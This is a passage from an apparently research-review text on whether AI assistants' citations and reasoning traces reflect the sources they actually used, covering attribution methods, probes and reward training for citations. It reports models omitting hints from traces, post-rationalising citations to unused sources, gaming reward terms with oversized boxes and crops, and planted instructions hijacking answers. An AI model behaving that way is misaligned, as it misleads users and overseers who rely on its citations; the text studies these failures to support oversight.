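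The positive results also come from text, mostly yes/no answers based on descriptions of people, and from models with no obvious reason to mislead. To adapt the method to citations, an observer could predict whether the answer will change when the date on the plaque is edited to 1912, first without seeing the trace and then with it. The improvement in the observer's predictions would show how much traces reveal about reliance on images.

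### What to infer from a mention or a silence

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a reasoning trace is not enough to explain a model's answer without further checks, though they still recommend traces for monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that much of the evidence against traces treats incomplete accounts as false. In their tests on three small text models, at least 80% of the traces behind hint-driven answers did not mention the hint. But the hint still influenced some of those answers partly through the trace.

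They also generated many traces for each question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 gemma-3-4b traces mentioned it was close to 90%. A 13% chance per trace is enough to produce that figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 89%. At that rate, someone who read only one trace would usually see no mention of the hint. Extra traces hardly helped with hints hidden in metadata or formatting.

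When a reasoning trace doesn't mention a source, that is stronger evidence that the model didn't use it if the model usually mentions sources of that kind when it does use them. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers relied on a photograph, and the model names the photograph in 80% of those and in 10% of the others. It then names the photograph in 31 traces, and 24 of those answers (77%) did rely on it. Of the 69 answers whose traces don't name it, only 6 (9%) relied on it. If the model never names photographs, the lack of a mention is uninformative, and the chance that any one answer relied on the photograph stays at 30%. In the test with boxed objects, silence from the eight models without reinforcement learning was uninformative in this way.

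A mention is better evidence if it includes a detail that the model couldn't easily have known or guessed, such as a misspelling on the plaque. This shows that the model read the plaque, though not that the plaque decided the answer. A plain "I followed the caption" also deserves some weight, particularly if the model had been reasoning towards a different answer until then. "Looking at the photograph, I see 1907" deserves less, because a model that remembers the date could write the same sentence. To check, the auditor can edit the plaque and see whether both the sentence and the answer change.

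## Computing attribution from outside the model's own words

Editing the plaque tests one source, but an assistant may have ten. To compare them, an auditor can compute an attribution score for each source, a number for how much it contributed to the answer. The scores come from the model's probabilities or internal activity, not from anything the model writes about its sources. Commercial models mostly don't expose this information, so outsiders can compute the scores only for open models.

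### Removing sources at random

Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced ContextCite in 2024 to find the parts of an input that led a model to write a given statement. The method keeps the answer fixed and works as follows:

1. remove a random subset of the sources, giving each a 50% chance of staying;
2. compute the probability *p* that the model would still write the statement, given the same question and the same earlier part of the answer;
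3. convert *p* to log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1;
4. repeat this 32 to 256 times and fit a weighted sum to the results:

log odds ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*₁ is 1 if source 1 is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight *w*₁ is that source's attribution score. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence text, and 32 random removals were enough to show that two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer.

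Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the scores by removing the top-scoring sentences and measuring how far the answer's probability fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat four other methods, including leave-one-out, on three text datasets. It also identifies influential sources that an assistant might never cite. When malicious instructions that the researchers planted in a source took over the answer, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

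The invented probabilities for the library show what the weights can and can't distinguish. The table shows the weighted sum fitted to all four combinations of photograph and passage, without the LASSO penalty.

| Case | Weight of photograph | Weight of passage |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant: either source gives the year | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Memory: the model knows the year | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Joint: the model needs both sources | 2.57 | 2.57 |

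A weight of 2.32 multiplies the odds of "1907" by about 10, while a weight of 0.13 multiplies them by about 1.1. The memory case has clearly different weights, but the redundant and joint cases have similar ones, because a weighted sum can't represent "either one is enough" or "both are needed".

Extra copies of a fact cause a worse problem, because they can make an answer that came entirely from the sources look like one from memory. Suppose five sources give the year, any one of them raises the year's probability from 0.10 to 0.90, and further copies add nothing. Each copy then matters only when the other four are removed, which happens in 1 of 16 random removals. Its weight is therefore about 0.27, almost the same as the passage's weight in the memory case.

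### Why attention isn't enough

Running a model 32 times per statement takes a lot of compute. Using attention weights takes much less, because the model computes them anyway. As the model writes each word, every attention head assigns weights to earlier positions in the input, which determine how much information the head takes from each position.

Hu and colleagues examined attention weights in Qwen2-VL-7B on their citation benchmark. After they adjusted for the length of each source, text received 83.7% of the attention in the early layers and 77.5% in the later ones. They also had the model continue a sentence that ended "According to Figure". The model named the right figure, but much of its attention went to labels such as "[1]" and "Figure 2" rather than to the figure itself.

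An attention weight shows where a head attends, but not what information it picks up there or whether the answer depends on it. A model can use a figure even if its later layers attend little to it, because a label that follows the image can already hold information from it by the time those layers read the label. A head can also attend strongly to an image and pass on nothing that affects the answer.

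*The Cost of Context* (2026) found that adding retrieved text reduced attention to the image whether or not the model answered correctly, so low attention to the image is poor evidence of a mistake. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) tested three small multimodal models and found that the pattern of attention over the image explained at most 8% of the variation in whether answers were correct. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same limit and describes attention as "causally necessary, not informationally sufficient". The last two papers tried to predict whether answers were correct, which is different from identifying the source the model used, because a model can rely on an image and still misread it.

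The ContextCite experiments tested attention as a measure of influence more directly. Attention averaged over all heads did nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. An auditor who had checked it only on Llama-3-8B would have trusted it too much on Phi-3-mini.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang and colleagues address this by learning which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, gives each head *h* a coefficient θₕ and scores a source *s* as

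score(*s*) = Σ θₕ × *A*ₕ(*s*),

where *A*ₕ(*s*) is the attention that head *h* pays to the source while the model writes the statement. To find the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 training examples, removed random parts of each input 32 times, and chose the values that best predicted the effects. That costs about 64,000 runs for each model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

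One example shows why the average fails. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attended to the three distances in the text (27, 21 and 25 yards), and two others attended to apparently unrelated words. The plain average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word, while AT2 learned to favour heads like the first.

Across several text datasets, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new weighted sum to many removals for every answer. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging worked badly, and when AT2 was trained on a general dataset instead of the task at hand. Attention can therefore be good evidence of influence once it is calibrated against removals, though this calibration has not been tested on images.

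### Following an image through the reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, a source may affect the answer mainly through the reasoning. The model might read a plaque in a photograph, write "The plaque reads 1907", and then take the year from its own sentence. A method that measures only the direct link between the photograph and the final answer will miss most of the photograph's influence.

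VTRACE, which Yuan and colleagues present in *Tracing the Evidence*, follows these indirect routes. It scores every word of the prompt and every patch of the image in three stages.

VTRACE first estimates how much each position contributes directly to each later one. The estimate combines the attention weight with the information the attention head passes on, and counts only contributions that point in the same direction as the change at the receiving position. VTRACE also subtracts what all image patches, or all words of the prompt, have in common, so the score reflects what is particular to each patch or word.

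It then adds up all the routes from an input to the answer. If the matrix *W* holds the direct contributions and γ sets how much longer routes count, the total is

*R* = γ*W* + γ²*W*² + γ³*W*³ + … = (*I* − γ*W*)⁻¹ − *I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because influence runs only from earlier positions to later ones. For example, suppose a patch of the plaque contributes 0.1 directly to "1907", 0.5 to the word "plaque" in the reasoning, and "plaque" contributes 0.6 to "1907". With γ = 1, the patch's total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. A word in the encyclopedia passage with a direct contribution of 0.2 would rank above the patch on direct links alone, but below it once the indirect route counts.

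The last stage rescales the image scores so that the balance between image and text matches their two-player Shapley values. This changes how patches rank against words but not against each other.

In one of the paper's examples, the evidence was an officer's cap. Out of 176 image patches, direct attribution ranked the cap 164th, following only the strongest route ranked it 51st, and adding up all routes ranked it 2nd.

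Yuan and colleagues tested the scores on six sets of visual reasoning questions. They measured how quickly the original response became less probable as they removed inputs in order of score, and how quickly it recovered as they restored them in the same order. VTRACE did 18.0% better than the best earlier method on removal and 7.1% better on recovery. Most of the improvement came from adding up the routes. Leaving out that stage lowered the recovery score from 0.610 to 0.470, while leaving out the balance between image and text lowered it only to 0.602.

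These tests remove inputs but keep the model's reasoning. If the sentence "The plaque reads 1907" stays, the model is still likely to answer "1907" without the photograph. VTRACE can trace credit back through that sentence, but it doesn't show what the model would have written if it had never seen the photograph. Yuan and colleagues also haven't extended their tests to several images or long documents, as a citation auditor would need.

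| Method | Access needed | Cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Probability of a fixed answer | 32 to 256 runs per statement | Text |
| AT2 | Attention weights | Less than half a run, after about 64,000 training runs | Text, including reasoning |
| VTRACE | Attention weights and other internal activity | About 0.26 seconds per response | Questions about images |

### Contribution and origin

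Abbas and colleagues tested whether attribution scores can detect answers from memory. They compared ten methods on claims that their substitution test had labelled as coming from memory or from the passages. They measured each method by its AUROC, as they did for support checkers. This is the chance that a method rates a random memory claim as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5.

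| What the method measures | Mean AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| Change in the prediction at the disputed value, with and without sources (two methods) | 0.79 |
| The same kind of change over the whole sentence (two methods) | 0.67 and 0.70 |
| Whether the passages are sufficient or necessary (two methods) | 0.67 and 0.59 |
| Effect of leaving out one passage at a time (two methods) | 0.61 and 0.62 |
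| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
| A likelihood margin between memory and evidence | 0.46 |

ContextCite was run only on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random removals per claim. It scored 0.507, compared with 0.541 for leave-one-out on the same claims. With only 35 memory claims, the 95% interval for ContextCite runs from 0.413 to 0.605, so the two methods can't be reliably ranked.

Abbas and colleagues explain the weak results by distinguishing how much a passage contributes to a claim from whether the claim came from it. Suppose a model assigns 1907 a probability of 0.60 from memory, and the plaque raises this to 0.95. The plaque contributed, but the score doesn't show whether the year in the model's answer came from the plaque or from memory.

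The comparison is also less damaging to ContextCite than it looks from the number alone. The labels record whether the model kept a claim after an edit contradicted it. A method could measure each passage's influence on an answer perfectly and still not predict how the model would react to a contradiction. The result shows that auditors shouldn't use ContextCite as a memory detector, but it doesn't show that ContextCite fails at the task Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed it for.

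The best signal is limited because nearly all its useful information concerns what the model knew before it saw any sources. The signal measures how much the model's uncertainty about the disputed value changes when the passages are removed. If the model already knows the year, it is fairly certain without the passages, so the change is small and the claim looks suspicious. On five of the six models, uncertainty without the passages worked about as well as the change, with AUROCs within 0.02 of each other. Uncertainty with the passages present was no better than guessing.

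The substitution test showed that a model may still follow its sources when it has already learned a fact. Among the claims that Qwen2.5-7B had already learned, the signal's AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.651. Auditors most need help with these claims, because a model that hasn't learned the year can do little but take it from a source.

In practice, the auditor also wouldn't know which value to check. When Abbas and colleagues scored every number in an answer and used the most suspicious one, the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668. Computing the signal takes only two runs, one with the passages and one without. The researchers did not test methods that read attention or hidden states, so it is unknown how well AT2 or VTRACE would do.

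### When a warning is worth showing

A detector with an AUROC of 0.79 may still be too inaccurate to use. Suppose an assistant adds a warning to citations that look like answers from memory. Let *c* be the cost of missing a memory claim, relative to the cost of a false warning, and let precision be the share of warnings that are right. Each correct warning saves *c* and each false one costs 1, so warnings pay only if precision × *c* is greater than 1 − precision, or

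precision > 1 / (1 + *c*).

If missing a memory claim is as bad as doubting a sound citation, warnings do more good than harm only when more than half of them are right. The highest precision that Abbas and colleagues found for any model was 0.45. At that rate, 100 warnings correctly flag 45 memory claims and cast doubt on 55 sound citations, a net loss of 10. If missing a memory claim is three times as bad, the required precision drops to 0.25, and the same 100 warnings give a net gain of 3 × 45 − 55 = 80.

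A value of *c* above 1 seems reasonable, since a false warning only makes the reader check a citation that turns out to be fine. But even at three to one, the detector reduced weighted errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, by 3% and 7% for two other models, and not at all for the remaining three. The largest reduction was 46%, for Qwen2.5-14B at five to one, but putting a warning on every claim would already have achieved 20%, because about one in five of that model's scored claims came from memory.

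### Scoring answers that ignore the image

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops a comparable score for images. It records the answer a model would give from the text alone, then uses Shapley values to measure how far each word and each region of the image shifts the full prediction towards or away from that answer. The language prior bias (LPB) score is high when the words shift the prediction towards the text-only answer and the image doesn't shift it away. A model that says a banana is yellow when the image shows it isn't should score high.

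Estimating the Shapley values for one question took 23 seconds and 1,500 runs. The researchers trained a small network to predict the values from the model's internal activity, which reduced the time to 0.13 seconds. LPB scores based on the predicted values correlated at about 0.99 with those from the slower method.

In tests of nine models on pictures that contradict common sense, 96% of the answers in the lowest tenth of LPB scores were correct, compared with 15% in the highest tenth. LPB detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.835. On two sets of ordinary photographs, tested with only one model, the AUROC fell to 0.63 and 0.64.

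The figure is high partly because of which pictures were chosen. When an image contradicts common sense, the text-only answer is usually wrong, so an answer close to it will usually be wrong too. An auditor could probably learn much the same thing by asking the question without the image and comparing the answers.

Like the best signal for text, LPB has difficulty when the model already knows the answer. If a model remembers that the library dates from 1907 and also reads that date on the plaque, the photograph gets no credit, because the formula credits an image only for moving the model away from its text-only answer, which was already 1907. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues acknowledge that the score is meaningful only when the correct answer requires the image and can't be inferred from the question.

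### What drives the citation marker

The scores so far concern the answer, but the marker may have different causes. In their activation-copying experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, van Dort and Heuss measured the effect of each copy as

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the model's preference for citing in one run: "clean" with the relevant document, "corrupted" with the irrelevant one, and "patched" with a copied activation. A score of 1 means that the copy fully restored that preference, and 0 means that it had no effect.

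The effects suggest that name matching starts in the earliest layer, many components in layers 10 to 20 then add to the preference for citing, and a few late components make the bracket the more likely output. Because citing was easier to break than to restore, van Dort and Heuss infer that it requires several conditions at once.

They then tried to control the citing by scaling the outputs of these components:

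- multiplying them by 1.2 restored more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on the answers;
- multiplying them by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents, with a small loss of accuracy.

Citations can change while answers stay the same, which supports the idea that citing runs partly alongside answering. But across the full set of short factual questions, turning the components up also produced slightly more citations to irrelevant documents. The components therefore seem to control how readily the model cites, not how truthfully.

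The same components had some effect on 6,808 harder questions that require several documents. The share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, which is still very low. Some answers may not have counted only because they wrote "from Document 1" instead of using a citation marker. The share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%, so the components must affect more than citation.

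The detailed map covers only one small text model and is based on questions with a single sentence template. It identifies components but not the routes between them. If multimodal models match names in the same way, the assistant in the library example might cite the encyclopedia passage, which contains the words "Marden Street library", even when it got the year from a plaque that shows only "1907". Repeating the experiment with images would test this.

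### Probes for answers that don't need the image

Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to detect from a multimodal model's internal activity when an answer doesn't depend on the image. They ran each question with and without its image. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the with-image response a mirage. If the response without the image contained doubt or an objection that the image was missing, they labelled the with-image response a non-mirage.

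To keep the probes from just learning which topics produce mirages, the researchers paired two wordings of the same question about the same image, where the two had received opposite labels. They also trained a classifier on the words of the responses alone. The table shows accuracy for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Questions | Words only | Activity with the image | Difference between the two runs |
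|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology images (VQA-RAD) | 59% | 72% | 96% |
| College-level problems (MMMU-Pro) | 55% | 58% | 79% |
| Medical exam questions (MedXpertQA) | 45% | 57% | 76% |

The method in the middle column is the most useful for an auditor because it requires only the original run. Those probes did clearly better than chance on radiology images but only slightly better on the other two sets. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one where the wording of the question reveals the answer and one where the model behaves as if it had seen an image that isn't there. Radiology questions would mostly produce the second kind, which might be easier to detect. They present this as a hypothesis because they didn't change the model's internal activity to see whether its answers changed.

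The labels also limit what the probes can establish. If a model reads the plaque but could also have answered from memory, the researchers may wrongly label its answer a mirage, and a probe that matched the labels perfectly would repeat the mistake. The difference probe's high accuracy adds little for an auditor, because the probe needs a second run without the image, and an auditor with both runs can compare the answers directly.

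## Training models to cite what they used

Besides testing finished models for false citations, developers can try to train models to produce fewer of them, often with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Citations become more faithful only if the score depends on what the model used, and in most published work it doesn't.

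### Rewarding correct answers

Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents, models trained to write search queries, read the results and answer. Their developers rewarded them mainly for final answers that matched a reference. All three agents started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so Khan and Bhuyan could compare each one with the model it came from. They switched off the agents' own searching, gave every model the same five passages, and measured how often a citation moved to a passage with planted words:

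| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Eleven of the twelve differences from the base model could be due to chance. The exception was R-Search, which did 3.0 points worse than the base model on RAGTruth, though this difference was no longer significant when the researchers planted the words in a passage from another question.

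The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 points. That is half the base rate on Natural Questions, so training could have prevented a quarter of the moved citations there without the researchers noticing. No improvement on RAGTruth could reach 7 points, but the estimates there are precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 0.7 points for any agent.

Khan and Bhuyan attribute this to the reward, which is the same whichever passage an agent's marker names. That is plausible, but the agents were also working in unfamiliar conditions. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. If training improves citations only when an agent chooses its own sources, this experiment would not show the improvement.

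Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to the reward, so that an agent loses points when its citation moves to the passage with the planted words. An agent could learn to avoid that penalty without citing more truthfully. For example, the planted words always come at the end of a passage, so an agent could learn to ignore stray words there. The penalty also wouldn't apply to a false citation that stays the same when the words are planted.

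Other developers do reward citations that support the answer, whether or not the model used them. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a judge model scores how well each claim's citation supports it, from 0 to 1, much like MCiteBench's citation recall. A claim without a citation gets 0 if the judge rates it as needing one. Suppose an assistant gives 1907 from memory as the date of the Marden Street library. The claim could get 0 on this part of the reward without a citation, but it gets 1 if the assistant cites a photograph of the plaque that it never used. The reward would therefore train the assistant to post-rationalise, even though the citation helps a user check the date.

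*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adds a penalty for irrelevant citations, to stop agents from citing everything they retrieve. The penalty doesn't stop a model from citing the unused photograph, because that photograph is relevant.

### Rewarding boxes that match annotations

*VISA* uses supervised training to teach a model to reproduce example outputs, each containing an answer and a box around the evidence on a page scan. One of its two datasets, Wiki-VISA, contains Wikipedia pages with questions and evidence that people chose. The other, Paper-VISA, contains pages from biomedical papers, with questions that a model wrote about a selected region of each page. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the annotated box (IoU) is at least 0.5.

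| Model and input | Wiki boxes | Wiki answers | Paper boxes | Paper answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 72B model, correct page only | 1.5% | 60.4% | 1.5% | 43.1% |
| Trained 7B model, correct page only | 54.2% | 65.2% | 68.2% | 43.8% |
| Trained 7B model, correct page and two others | 32.3% | 41.8% | 59.9% | 39.2% |

The untrained model could answer many of the questions but almost never drew a correct box. Part of its difficulty was writing coordinates. When given the text of each region in a numbered list, it picked the right region for 43.5% of the Paper-VISA questions.

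Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Look as You Think*, ask for a box at each reasoning step that refers to the page, as well as one for the answer. They first train the model on worked examples that people have checked, then use reinforcement learning on 5% of the original question-answer pairs. The reward has four parts:

- a correct answer;
- a final box that overlaps the annotated box by more than 0.5, on the right page;
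- reasoning steps whose wording resembles the contents of their boxes, as scored by a retrieval model;
- the required output format.

With only the correct Wikipedia page as input, the trained model drew 53.7% of its final boxes correctly. The paper presents this as a large improvement over VISA, for which it lists 28.3%. But VISA's own paper reports 54.2%, so it is unclear whether the new method draws better boxes.

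Liu, Luo and colleagues also limited how much the boxes may overlap, because the model could game the third part of the reward by reusing one large box for several steps. They give this part of the reward only when the answer is accurate enough. When they removed that condition and the rewards for the answer and final box, the step score on sets of Wikipedia pages rose from 71.8 to 81.7, but correct answers fell from 64.5% to 31.7% and correct final boxes from 38.0% to 22.5%. A model can evidently learn to write sentences that resemble its boxes while getting worse at the task.

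MCite-RL, the system by Zhao and colleagues, narrows the image down before answering:

1. it retrieves a page image for the question;
2. it reasons about the image and crops it to a smaller region;
3. it retrieves or crops again until it has found the evidence;
4. it writes the answer and the final box together.

Two parts of the reward concern location. If *c*\* is the annotated box, *c*ₜ the last crop and *c* the final box, they are

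crop reward = |*c*ₜ ∩ *c*\*| / |*c*\*|

box reward = |*c* ∩ *c*\*| / |*c* ∪ *c*\*|,

where the bars stand for area. The crop reward checks that the model hasn't cut away any evidence, and the box reward is IoU. Keeping the whole photograph of the plaque as the last crop would therefore earn the full crop reward, although a final box of that size would earn almost nothing. The total reward also includes points for retrieving the right image early and for a correct answer, and it is zero if the model skips a required stage.

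The model needs the box reward to keep its boxes tight. On Wiki-VISA, the 7B version had an average IoU of 36.1 out of 100 with both rewards and 20.6 with neither. With only the crop reward, the average fell to 13.2, because the model learned to make its crops too large.

Zhao and colleagues report gains over plain RAG of 26.16 points in IoU (their published table gives 26.96) and 5.89 points in answer accuracy, averaged over two model sizes and three datasets. Most of the accuracy gain comes from Wiki-VISA, which also supplied the training questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy changed by between −1.9 and +4.5 points, with an average of +1.4, while IoU rose by 17 to 30 points.

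### Does a matching box show what the model used?

A box that matches the annotation shows that the model can find the evidence, but not that the answer came from it. A model that answers "1907" from memory and then boxes the plaque earns the same reward as one that read the date on the plaque.

These papers show that box accuracy and answer accuracy can vary separately. The VISA model trained only on Paper-VISA answered 42.6% of the Wikipedia questions correctly but drew only 0.2% of the boxes correctly. When Zhao and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers, the average IoU on Wiki-VISA rose from 36.1 to 41.7, while accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.2%.

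The worked examples can also teach a model to justify an answer it already has. To prepare MCite-RL for reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct answers and annotated boxes, then had it write 2,417 sequences of searching, cropping and answering. The examples therefore look like searches for an unknown answer, even though GPT-5 already had the answer and its location when it wrote them.

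None of the three papers reports hiding or changing the boxed region to see whether the answer changes. VISA comes closest, testing its trained model on questions with the correct page missing. The model correctly declined to answer 82.2% of the Wikipedia questions, but it answered another 8.8% correctly. VISA suggests that the model remembered or guessed these answers, or found them on one of the other pages. This didn't happen on Paper-VISA, where the questions are more specific to their pages. The test shows that the model can sometimes answer without the annotated page, but not how often it answers without relying on that page when it is present.

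Liu, Luo and colleagues also tested questions with the correct page missing, but reported only how well the model declined to answer. Zhao and colleagues used a judge model to check whether the boxed region supported the answer. For the 7B model on Wiki-VISA, 44.8% of responses passed, although 60.0% of the answers were correct. In at least 15% of responses, therefore, the answer was correct but the judge rejected the box.

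Training can also penalise true citations, because a model gets no reward for drawing a box around a copy of a fact that isn't listed as evidence. This can encourage the model to box a listed copy it hadn't used. In the multimodal benchmark MMDocRAG, Yuan and colleagues found that 28% of questions had an unlisted source that could supply a required fact by itself. When they gave credit for such sources, a model trained on the benchmark's citations rose from 20th to 4th place among 91 systems. In another benchmark, they found that the wrong evidence pages were listed for 12 of 220 questions. Rewarding a box around any valid copy would remove the penalty for citing an unlisted one.

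A reliance test would hide the region and compare the effect with that of hiding something else. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) did this for the regions that received the most attention from one part of a model. Masking them lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. The model relied on those regions to answer the questions, although it hadn't cited them. The same test would work for boxes, as long as the control regions also contain text or objects rather than empty background.

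Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested two models that zoom in on parts of an image as they reason. Replacing each crop with one from the wrong part of the image, while leaving the written reasoning unchanged, barely affected accuracy. Inserting mistakes into the written reasoning affected it much more. They attribute this to rewards that encourage models to crop without checking whether the crop is useful.

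That may be right, but the test probably understates how much the models use their crops, because the written reasoning can still contain what a model read in the original crop. For a fair test, the researchers would have to replace the crop before the model describes it, then let the model write the rest again.

To address this, they reward crops from which a separate model can answer correctly, and prefer small ones. This should give users better evidence to check. But a crop can be enough for the separate model even if the original model got its answer elsewhere.

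### Rewarding a source's influence

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a citation according to how the cited text affects the model's own statement. Let *r* be the statement, *C* all the text in the input and *E* the cited part. The method uses two measurements:

- drop = ln *p*(*r* | *C*) − ln *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*), which measures necessity;
- hold = ln *p*(*r* | *E*) − ln *p*(*r* | *C*), which measures sufficiency.

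When they are added, the term for the full input cancels out:

reward = ln *p*(*r* | *E*) − ln *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

With the invented probabilities for the library, the possible citations for "1907" would earn:

| Case | No citation | Photograph | Passage | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: either source gives the year | −2.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.22 |
| Memory: the model knows the year | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
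| Joint: the model needs both sources | −2.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.89 |

The reward favours citing both sources in the redundant and joint cases, which makes sense. In the memory case, all the scores are close to zero because the system could have answered without the sources, but a system that always picks the highest score would still cite both. A developer could prevent this by requiring a minimum score before the system shows any citation.

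Chuang and colleagues first used the reward without training. For each statement, their model generated ten sets of citations, and the system kept the set with the highest score, leaving the statement unchanged. They then trained the model on 2,000 examples to prefer these citations to its original ones. On a benchmark of questions about long texts, average citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection alone, 77.9 with training alone and 79.1 with both.

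The selected citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, so the model could also learn to just cite more text. On one of the benchmark's datasets, the model did this when trained on them directly, and F1 fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter originals, so that length no longer identified the preferred citation. F1 then rose to 71.5.

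SelfCite is the only method here that uses influence to train citations, but in its evaluation GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement. Chuang and colleagues did not report a separate test of whether the model relied on those sentences, so the higher F1 doesn't show that the citations became more faithful. ContextCite, which estimates each sentence's influence by repeatedly removing parts of the context, scored only 68.9 on the same benchmark with a related model. Because an influential sentence may not support the statement, this lower score doesn't show that ContextCite is worse at finding what the model used.

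As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a version of SelfCite for images. The closest method is *Evidence-RL* (2026), which trains answers rather than citations. For each answer, it blanks out an object in the image by replacing the model's internal representation of that region with an average of its surroundings. It does the same to other regions of similar size and compares how much less likely the answer becomes:

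*m* = tanh[(drop for the object − average drop for other regions) / (standard deviation of those drops + ε)]

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A correct answer earns nearly the full reward if it depends mainly on the object, about half if *m* is 0, and almost nothing if it depends mainly on other regions. The comparison stops a model from earning the reward just by reacting to missing pieces of the image.

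This training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on nine benchmarks from 61.2 to 67.1, compared with 64.0 for the best earlier training method. Those scores measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence that the model relies more on the right regions.

The formula could also give nearly the full reward to an answer that comes almost entirely from the model's memory. Because it divides by the standard deviation, a drop of 0.02 can score as highly as a drop of 2 if the other regions' drops vary a hundred times less. The object boxes come from an existing image dataset and may not contain the evidence for a particular question.

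*Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) takes a related approach. The researchers mask the important parts of an image, collect the model's answers, and train the model not to give those answers when it can see the whole image. Such methods are meant to make the answer depend on the image, whereas SelfCite leaves the answer unchanged and is meant to make the citation match it. If training makes an assistant read the plaque more often, its citations of the plaque will also be true more often, even if the way it cites doesn't change.

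A multimodal SelfCite could combine the two approaches. It would propose several boxes for a fixed answer, cover each one in turn, and compare the drop in the answer's probability with the drop from covering similar regions elsewhere. It would also need to cover combinations of boxes, in case a fact appears more than once.

### Choosing the evidence before writing

Developers can also limit what the model sees when it writes. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) does this for text in three steps:

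1. the system selects the relevant passages from the sources;
2. it groups and orders them, with one group for each planned sentence;
3. it writes the answer sentence by sentence.

The selected passages then serve as the citations, so the model doesn't have to find a matching source afterwards. For the library, the system would select the plaque, pass only that crop and the question to the writing model, and attach the citation itself.

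If the writing model receives only the cited source, it can't have taken the year from an uncited one. That guarantee is stronger than any the rewards provide, but the model could still ignore the crop and give the library's date, 1907, from memory. The selection step can also hide an uncited source's influence. A selector with access to every source could get 1907 from the encyclopedia passage, then choose the plaque because it shows the same year.

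*Loud and Clear* (2026) applies the idea to page scans by whiting out everything except the selected regions. One question asked how many economic concepts and data sources a passage listed. With the whole page visible, the model answered three of each, which matched the abstract. With only the selected passage visible, it correctly answered four concepts and three data sources. The passage looked the same and stayed in the same place, so hiding the rest of the page changed the answer. The paper rightly notes that this doesn't show where the model attended internally.

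Selecting too little can remove context that the writing model needs. In *Q-CueGraph* (2026), 14% of 19,221 crops that contained the correct answer still led to a wrong answer when the model was given only the crop. Selecting more reduces that risk but makes the citations less specific. *HierDoc* (2026) instructs its selector to treat missing evidence as worse than a few extra regions. If the writing model receives five regions, any fact it read from the page can be traced only to those five as a group.

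*Faithful in Steps* (Liu, Ru and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder version of this approach for questions that combine text and images. Its system splits a question into simpler ones and removes distracting sources before the model writes a cited answer. The model then has fewer sources it could cite wrongly, but it still chooses among those that remain.

Choosing the evidence first also makes the result easier to test. An auditor can give the writing model a blank crop and check whether it still gives the right year. A substitution test only requires editing the plaque in the selected crop, because the writing model receives no other copy of the date.

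## Overseeing assistants that browse the web

A browsing assistant can read dozens of pages and screenshots before it answers. Whoever oversees it, such as a company reviewing its own product or an editor approving a research report, can't read them all and has to depend on the citations. So it matters whether the assistant used the source it cites or the source only agrees with the answer.

### What overseers need citations for

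The argument for true attribution runs as follows:

1. Overseers see only a few of the sources that an assistant read.
2. They use citations to decide what to check, to trace an error or a planted falsehood to its page, and to judge whether pieces of evidence are independent.
3. A source that supports the answer but didn't influence it misdirects all of these uses.

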